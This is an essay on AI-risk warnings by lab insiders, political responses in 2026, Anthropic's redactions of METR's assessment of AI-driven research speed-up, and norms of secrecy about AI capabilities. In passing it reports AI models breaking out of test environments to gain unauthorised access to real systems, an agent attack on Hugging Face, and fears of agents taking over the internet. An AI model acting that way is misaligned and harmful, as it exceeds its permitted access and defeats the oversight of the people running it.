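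"The people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all," wrote a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, and he gave the end of the decade as the date. He accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. He said OpenAI's staff hadn't grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff had but were convinced they must get there first because nobody else would be as careful. He also urged other researchers to think about whether to keep their heads down (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

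Company leaders had already said in 2023 that AI might cause extinction, but his claim about what they said in private was newer. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that the warnings were "not a marketing stunt", that many executives soften their language in the press to sound sensible, and that the same people had expressed fear to him privately. He was directly answering the suspicion that talk of extinction is advertising, and only someone who had worked inside the labs could give that answer.

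Saying this also cost Coxon money, because he left Anthropic after four months and employees don't own any of their shares until they have stayed for six. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still had a financial interest through his OpenAI shares, though a slowdown would presumably make them worth less. In the same interview he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he worried that it would have to. People who read only his post could easily have missed that distinction.

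Some of his former colleagues then backed him up. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance above 10% within a decade. He added that the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior people tended to be more worried. Newport pointed out in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that a former employee's alarm was nothing new, and he found the replies from current employees more shocking.

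The post had over 115 million views by the next day and more than 150 million by 10 September, according to Fortune (2026). That is about 25 times as many as Leike's post had. A view on X can mean that someone scrolled past, and most of these people had probably heard something similar before. Even so, a response this large is hard to reconcile with the idea that people had stopped listening. The post came after three years of forecasts by chief executives and six weeks after more than a thousand of Coxon's colleagues signed a letter.

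### Why this warning spread

Lichtenberg thought the difference lay mostly in the audience. When Hinton left Google, people were still marvelling at ChatGPT, and a warning had to persuade them on its own merits. By September 2026, many Americans already resented the industry for building data centres near their homes. Opinion had turned in February and March, around the time Sharma resigned. By the time Coxon wrote, 77% of people in one survey were worried that their electricity would cost more, and more than 70% in two others opposed a data centre in their area. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, had moved to pause or restrict construction.

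Luck may be part of the explanation. Something as trivial as the hour of posting can lead to an early burst of sharing, which can start the kind of cascade Lichtenberg describes.

He gives less weight to what the models had done that summer. PBS reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Five days before Coxon's post, the sponsors of the three strongest state laws on AI safety called such behaviour "a warning shot to us all" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026). Readers in September could connect Coxon's fears with reported incidents, which Sharma's readers couldn't do in February.

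Comparing Sharma with Coxon can't separate these explanations, because the data-centre backlash, the escaped models, the replies from Anthropic's staff and the bluntness of Coxon's wording all changed between one resignation and the next. Company leaders' forecasts of AGI had little to do with any of these changes. People's readiness to listen rose and fell with events. If attention depends on events in this way, a lab leader can't use it up permanently, and a researcher whom everyone ignored in February might have found an enormous audience by autumn.

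### Congress, the White House and the accord

Politicians reacted to Coxon within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister asked for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour member of parliament proposed a ban on developing out-of-control models. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the post with bringing three senators from opposite ends of the debate onto the same bill. Lichtenberg writes that Sanders had been working on legislation to pause AI development, so at least some of this activity may have begun earlier. Still, these are the clearest cases in which a single outside voice influenced lawmakers, who moved towards regulation.

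On 12 September, four days after the post, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. His reasons were AI's growing ability to build its successors and the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. Altman and Musk agreed with him. Amodei and Altman had probably been moving that way before Coxon spoke out, since Amodei had signed the July letter and Altman wrote that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI "in recent weeks".

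Trump replied on 14 September, calling the idea of AI "destroying Humanity" a hoax and claiming that a "SICK conspiracy" was under way against AI and data centres, which only China would enjoy. According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), he was pushing back against Amodei, Altman and Musk, who had asked for more government oversight. The best-documented explanation is therefore that he was responding to the lab leaders, with Coxon at most a background influence.

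Trump's allies did have the viral posts in mind. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, and his podcast co-hosts had suggested the previous week that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" timed for the election. Basu also notes that Trump put fear of AI in the same category as climate change and the investigation into his links with Russia. This resembles the loss of credibility that the writer of 2023 had feared, except that no forecast had failed. A warning can be discredited before events test it if people associate it with one political side.

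Two weeks later the administration's approach looked rather different:

| Date (2026) | Event | Known connection with the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| June | Order on voluntary vetting of new models | None possible; it came before the letter and Coxon |
| 29 July | Trump says "We're looking at controls" | Answer to a question about the escaped model; the letter appeared a day earlier |
| 8–10 September | Cruz and British politicians call AI a serious danger | Direct response to Coxon |
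| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower development | He cites the Hugging Face attack and AI that builds AI |
| 14 September | Trump calls the danger a hoax | Reply to Amodei, Altman and Musk |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a voluntary accord with Trump | Sequence only |
| 4 October | Trump announces an AI task force | Sequence only |

Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord covers internal controls, independent audits and oversight by company boards. Trump also planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) lists protections against AI systems gaining access they shouldn't have. These sound much more like a response to the summer's hacks than to Coxon's fear of extinction. The companies and the president supported a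 rapid expansion of data centres on the same day. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The task force followed on 4 October. The Washington Examiner reported that Trump had named it the "Super Intelligence Force" and put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge.

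Trump signed a safety agreement 15 days after calling the danger a hoax, but the warnings were not his only reason to change his tone. Midterm elections were approaching, and his position was unpopular. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites polls in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 60% wanted development to slow down even if China got ahead. Mike Rogers, a Republican running for the Senate, said that "we must slow down development of AI". Altman had also met Trump privately in the week of Coxon's post. Any of these could have mattered more than a stranger's resignation, and Trump had already chosen voluntary oversight in June.

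Although most Americans distrust the heads of AI companies, 60% of voters in one of those polls thought AI executives were "telling the truth about real dangers". By September 2026, the public found a chief executive's warning fairly believable, so an outsider who repeated it had less of an advantage than polls about trust alone would suggest. Voters also did not see acting on their fears as urgent, ranking AI 22nd among the issues they considered most important.

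### Whether anyone raced harder

None of these episodes produced a clear case of someone who heard a warning and set out to build AGI. On the morning of Trump's posts, American shares slipped because investors thought data centre construction might slow down. This was a small movement on a single day, but it was the opposite of the feared reaction.

Trump is the closest counterexample. He wanted to go faster, and he wrote, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He accepted that AI would be extremely powerful but rejected the claim that it was dangerous, and safety researchers used to worry that people would hear their warnings this way. But he hadn't learned about AI's power from them. Basu describes him as an accelerationist "from the start", and the warnings seem mostly to have made him defend a race he was already running.

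New racers take years to appear, so their absence is weaker evidence than it seems. Altman helped found OpenAI in 2015 but did not credit Yudkowsky with a part in the decision until 2023. If Coxon's post persuaded an engineer in Shenzhen or a minister in the Gulf that superintelligence was worth having, nobody would know by December 2026. AI was also improving so quickly for other reasons that nobody would notice a small extra push. In September, Anthropic said that AI was leading more than a quarter of its research and development work.

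### Forgotten warnings

Choosing famous episodes makes speaking out look more powerful than it is. Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about an unnamed former OpenAI engineer who was certain the company was months away from AI that would improve itself without limit. Many other researchers must have written posts that a few hundred people read, and the effects of those posts, good or bad, wouldn't show up in a history like this.

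Lichtenberg gives figures for three resignations, all unusual enough to be recalled in a business magazine. They drew about 1 million, 6 million and more than 100 million views. The average is above 35 million only because of Coxon's. A researcher who resigned in 2027 with a similar message would probably draw an audience closer to Sharma's.

None of these people was a complete outsider. Hinton had worked at Google, the July signatories still worked at the labs, and Coxon's post gained much of its force from colleagues who hadn't resigned. Their experience shows that people connected with a lab could still attract enormous attention long after its leaders had announced that AGI was coming. It is much weaker evidence of how the public would respond to an academic who has never worked at a lab. She can't report what executives say in private and has no shares to give up, so she would have to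 persuade people with her arguments.

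## What silence can still protect

Suppose a researcher at a frontier lab has watched an unreleased model finish a month of her work in an afternoon, and she knows which change in training made the difference. She reveals little by telling a newspaper that AGI may be near, because Altman, Amodei and Hassabis have made such forecasts for years. She reveals more if she describes what the model did, and much more if she explains the training change. No chief executive has published that explanation, so she can't justify publishing it on the grounds that it is already public.

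A conclusion can still help a competitor a little. A competitor who hears that AI is doing much of a lab's research learns that automating research works, which is a reason to try it. But the competitor must still work out how to do it, and the evidence behind the conclusion may reveal that.

### What METR published about Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 shows how much internal evidence a conclusion can depend on. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed employees about fifteen times and studied internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

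METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main measurement came from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Bot Mutiny reports that METR also guessed that AI was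 responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

Readers could see all these figures, but METR wrote that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and its stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose whether its findings depended on what Anthropic removed, and wrote that it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is when other experts would most want to see it.

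An earlier case shows that agreement on a conclusion can hide disagreement about the evidence. In a review published in May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, but found the evidence in the company's report inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a survey of people who used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests.

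### Principle or convenience

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is the one safety researchers once gave for their own silence. It also fits the company's 2023 practice of generally not publishing research on making AI more capable. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company withholds information such as compute and training details because it is commercially sensitive, and that other material could help malicious actors. Details of how to train a better model are a clear data hazard, and nothing Altman or Amodei has said about AGI makes them less dangerous.

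But a company that cared only about profit would remove the same details. Information that speeds up competitors hurts its business, and also hurts safety if acceleration is harmful. The redactions are therefore almost no evidence of which motive mattered more. Anthropic gave both reasons in a letter to the British parliament. Its head of UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), called the information "highly commercially sensitive" and said it could accelerate other developers.

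Anthropic's omissions are more revealing where no technique was at stake. In a public report in August, it wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR was able to read and in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

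Knowing that Anthropic was unsure whether its speed-up was slightly above or below two wouldn't help a competitor build anything, but the public could have used that information because it made the situation look more urgent. The August wording may have been careless rather than calculated, since the central estimate was below two, but it is still the best reason to doubt that Anthropic withheld only what would help a competitor. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

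But Anthropic let METR publish that criticism, along with a main finding that would alarm many people. A company using secrecy mainly to look safe would have tried to prevent both.

A better test is whether Anthropic will show the evidence to people who can't use it to build AI. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report. White refused on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions made it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company continued to assess. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case against publication, but said it did not rule out showing the material privately to a committee responsible for scrutinising AI.

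Anthropic could reasonably worry that a parliamentary committee would leak the report or be easy to hack. It could reduce much of that risk by letting a few members read the report in a secure room without keeping a copy. If it refused even that, concern about acceleration would be a much less convincing explanation for withholding the report. Byrne already thought Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition "over public safety".

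Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, sets a higher standard for evaluators. She wants them to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that scientists can form their own views and tell good evaluators from friendly ones. She accepts that companies will need to protect some intellectual property. Her example is a METR report she helped write on the attack on Hugging Face. The team published its methods but not its prompts or code, and she thinks a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as she can. Readers can't do this with the Anthropic assessment, which METR published six weeks later.

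Cotra also wants researchers at rival companies to read this evidence. She writes that competitors find it legally and socially difficult to share details privately, so they learn how to train models to behave well or how to monitor them from one another's public reports. Anthropic's redactions were meant to keep information from some of the same people. It would be fair to publish details that help rivals make their models safer and withhold details that help rivals make their models more capable. Some details will do both, and the company that would lose business by publishing them currently decides whether to publish.

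*Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* proposes a division between what labs publish and what they keep secret that leaves less to the company's judgement. Labs would publish what their best internal models can do and why they think those models are safe, and would let at least ten thousand outside researchers test the models under supervision. Without this openness, the essay warns, only a few dozen people might be checking whether the first AGI can be trusted. Labs would keep the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, secret so that terrorists couldn't copy the model. Rivals would benefit somewhat from learning which abilities are achievable, but they would not get a training method.

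### When the most optimistic person decides

Suppose ten researchers each know the same unpublished way to make models much more capable, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it should be published. If any of them can publish without asking the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With thirty researchers, it is about 96%.

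This is the unilateralist's curse. When many people can each act alone, the most optimistic one decides for everybody, even if nearly all the others judged correctly. If the ten researchers voted and published only with a majority, the chance of a mistake would fall to about 1 in 7,000, assuming their mistakes were independent. But people who have read the same essays and work for the same lab will often be wrong together, and then a vote is much less protection against a mistake.

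Altman's willingness to say that AGI is near is poor evidence that speaking is harmless. It shows that at least one person thought it wise, or profitable, to say so. Because of the unilateralist's curse, with so many people free to speak, somebody probably would have done so whether or not it was a good idea. But his announcement can't be taken back, so a researcher who repeats it is no longer making the decision for everyone, as she would be if she revealed an unpublished method.

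The opposite problem arises when any one person can block publication, because the most cautious person, or the one with the most to lose, then decides for everyone. Anthropic had this kind of veto over METR's evidence because it had the right to redact it.

In September 2023 Ajeya Cotra, a senior official at Open Philanthropy, tried to guard against the curse before she launched a funding programme. The programme would pay researchers to measure what systems built from language models could do in the real world. She expected the work to bring superhuman AI sooner, but thought it would do more good than harm by convincing people that timelines were short, if they were, and by making it possible to tie precautions to what models could do. To check whether she was just unusually optimistic, she asked 47 senior people who worked full-time on reducing existential risk from AI, and tried to include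 academics, lab staff, policy specialists and people from MIRI.

Of the 47 people she asked, 30 replied. Twenty-five were positive or leaned positive, one leaned negative, and four had no idea. At first, only 16 had liked the idea and 11 had felt torn. Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had been opposed, the 25 supporters would still have been a narrow majority of those she asked.

One reader objected that somebody independent should have run the survey. Cotra had a lot of influence over funding in the field, chose the recipients herself, and began her message by telling them what she wanted to launch. The replies weren't anonymous, so a researcher who might one day ask Open Philanthropy for money had a reason to be encouraging. We can't know how many replies this influenced. The objection makes the 25 to 1 result look less decisive, though it doesn't show that the programme was a bad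 idea.

In their written answers, respondents explained what would have changed their minds. One supporter thought small experiments costing less than $1 million were probably good, but would have opposed a $5 million effort to train leading models on a wide range of games. An undecided respondent feared that tests would create a false sense of security, and thought nobody had a workable plan for responding once a test revealed dangerous abilities.

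The survey was about paying for measurements of AI's abilities, so it doesn't show whether the same people wanted researchers to announce short timelines. The supporter who worried about the $5 million effort did say he was more confident that people should talk openly about existential risk from AI. A researcher with an unpublished result could use Cotra's method on a smaller scale by asking a few people likely to object, letting them answer anonymously, and agreeing beforehand to drop the plan to publish if most of them say no.

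### Whether one breach excuses the next

If a newspaper prints a politician's diagnosis, her doctor still shouldn't confirm it. Confirmation would make readers more certain, and other patients would wonder what else the doctor might discuss. The newspaper never promised to keep the diagnosis secret, so printing it doesn't release the doctor from the duty to do so. Altman likewise never joined the safety researchers who agreed not to speed up AI, so his forecasts don't show that they have abandoned that agreement.

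The comparison with medical confidentiality is weaker for forecasts than for methods. A patient has a right to privacy even when secrecy no longer protects her, whereas researchers kept quiet about AGI only because they expected silence to do some good. If it no longer does, keeping the norm out of loyalty helps nobody. But some silence also protects trust. METR can study unreleased models because labs expect it to respect their redactions. If it published a training detail because a rival had already revealed something similar, labs would probably give fewer evaluators access.

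Norms can also erode in small steps. Altman gives a date, so a researcher gives one too. A colleague adds the reason for the date, because nobody can check a date alone. Someone else describes the experiment behind the reason. Each can truthfully say he went only slightly further than the last person, but by the end they have published a method. Something like this happened on a small scale after the Conjecture employees' 2023 essay, when a reader named the main remaining obstacle to AGI once another writer had described it. The reader probably did little harm, but could have used the same excuse to share a more dangerous idea.

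Researchers can avoid this by comparing each statement with what competitors already know, rather than with the boldest thing anyone has said. They could also adopt a narrower norm against publishing untried methods or unreleased results, which would protect more than a rule against discussing timelines at all while restricting much less speech. The broader rule now forbids a lot of harmless speech, and people who break it without consequences may stop taking the rest of it seriously.

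### A call to publish nothing

A later online post argued for far more silence. Its author wanted researchers to share all ideas and results about AI, including work on safety, only with people they trusted. Many more people are trying to build superintelligence than to make it safe, and the builders have more money, so the author expected almost any published idea to help them more. On this view, the outcome depends on which group finishes first, so a paper that speeds up safety research by a month and AI development by two months leaves the world worse off.

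Like Bostrom, the author rejected the excuse that an idea is already public. The author argued that a ship that has 85% sailed is still better left there than pushed to 87%. Labelling an idea as dangerous doesn't help either, because developers then learn which ideas are powerful. The author admitted that researchers had no good system for sharing work privately and suggested that they keep it to themselves for now.

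One critic replied that nobody can think about making AI safe without thinking about AI, and that a civilisation's best people can't think well in "paranoid secrecy". The critic also asked where a ban on publishing would end. Music generators attract money to AI, and research on how primates see may improve computer vision. If publishing either is wrong, it is hard to justify Alan Turing or Charles Babbage publishing their work.

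One critic gave the more technical reply that good ideas are rarer than the author assumed. Most published AI papers do nothing to advance the field, the critic argued, and researchers ignore most new ideas because they have too many to try. They pay attention when an experiment shows that an idea works or when a respected researcher endorses it. "The valuable thing is not the idea itself," the critic wrote, but knowing which ideas are correct. Another commenter added that people outside the leading labs easily overestimate how new their ideas are because they can't see what the labs have already tried. Even this commenter advised researchers to think twice before publishing a trick they had tested and found to make training cheaper.

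These replies suggest that withholding test results is a more useful limit than a ban on all publication. An academic who speculates that two existing techniques might lead to AGI is probably giving competitors one more guess among thousands. A lab employee who says that her team combined them and it worked has saved competitors the work of testing the idea themselves. Much of the danger comes from revealing such results, so an outsider can explain her reasons for a short timeline more freely than an insider can. A famous outsider should be more careful, since her endorsement may persuade engineers to try an idea they would otherwise have ignored.

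### Silence that employers impose

Many insiders don't get to make this choice. On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, whom it later identified as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). It did not say what the information was.

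The researchers denied this in a letter a week later. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both accounts. Korbak wrote that he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job and nobody gave him further details. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies on a commitment to keep advanced AI systems open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details before sharing any material. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust.

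Both sides could be partly right. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still send it something he shouldn't, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people it finds troublesome. Outsiders can't judge without knowing what the three shared and what OpenAI's rules allowed.

Neither account depends on whether Altman had already said that AGI was near. OpenAI did not accuse the three of publishing a forecast, and Altman's forecasts did not permit them to share the company's documents. The risk of acceleration also depends on who received the information. A rival lab might use it to speed up AI development, but an evaluator that keeps it secret would not. A rule that treats METR like a competitor therefore protects the company more than it protects the public.

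Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) reports that the three also said OpenAI's handling of the dismissals had left former colleagues "afraid to speak". That fear could keep people from saying much that OpenAI's rules allow. Employees who don't know which message to METR got Korbak fired may send fewer messages, holding back some that OpenAI wants METR to receive. OpenAI could reduce that risk without revealing any secrets by telling its staff what kind of sharing had broken the rules and what they could still safely tell an evaluator.
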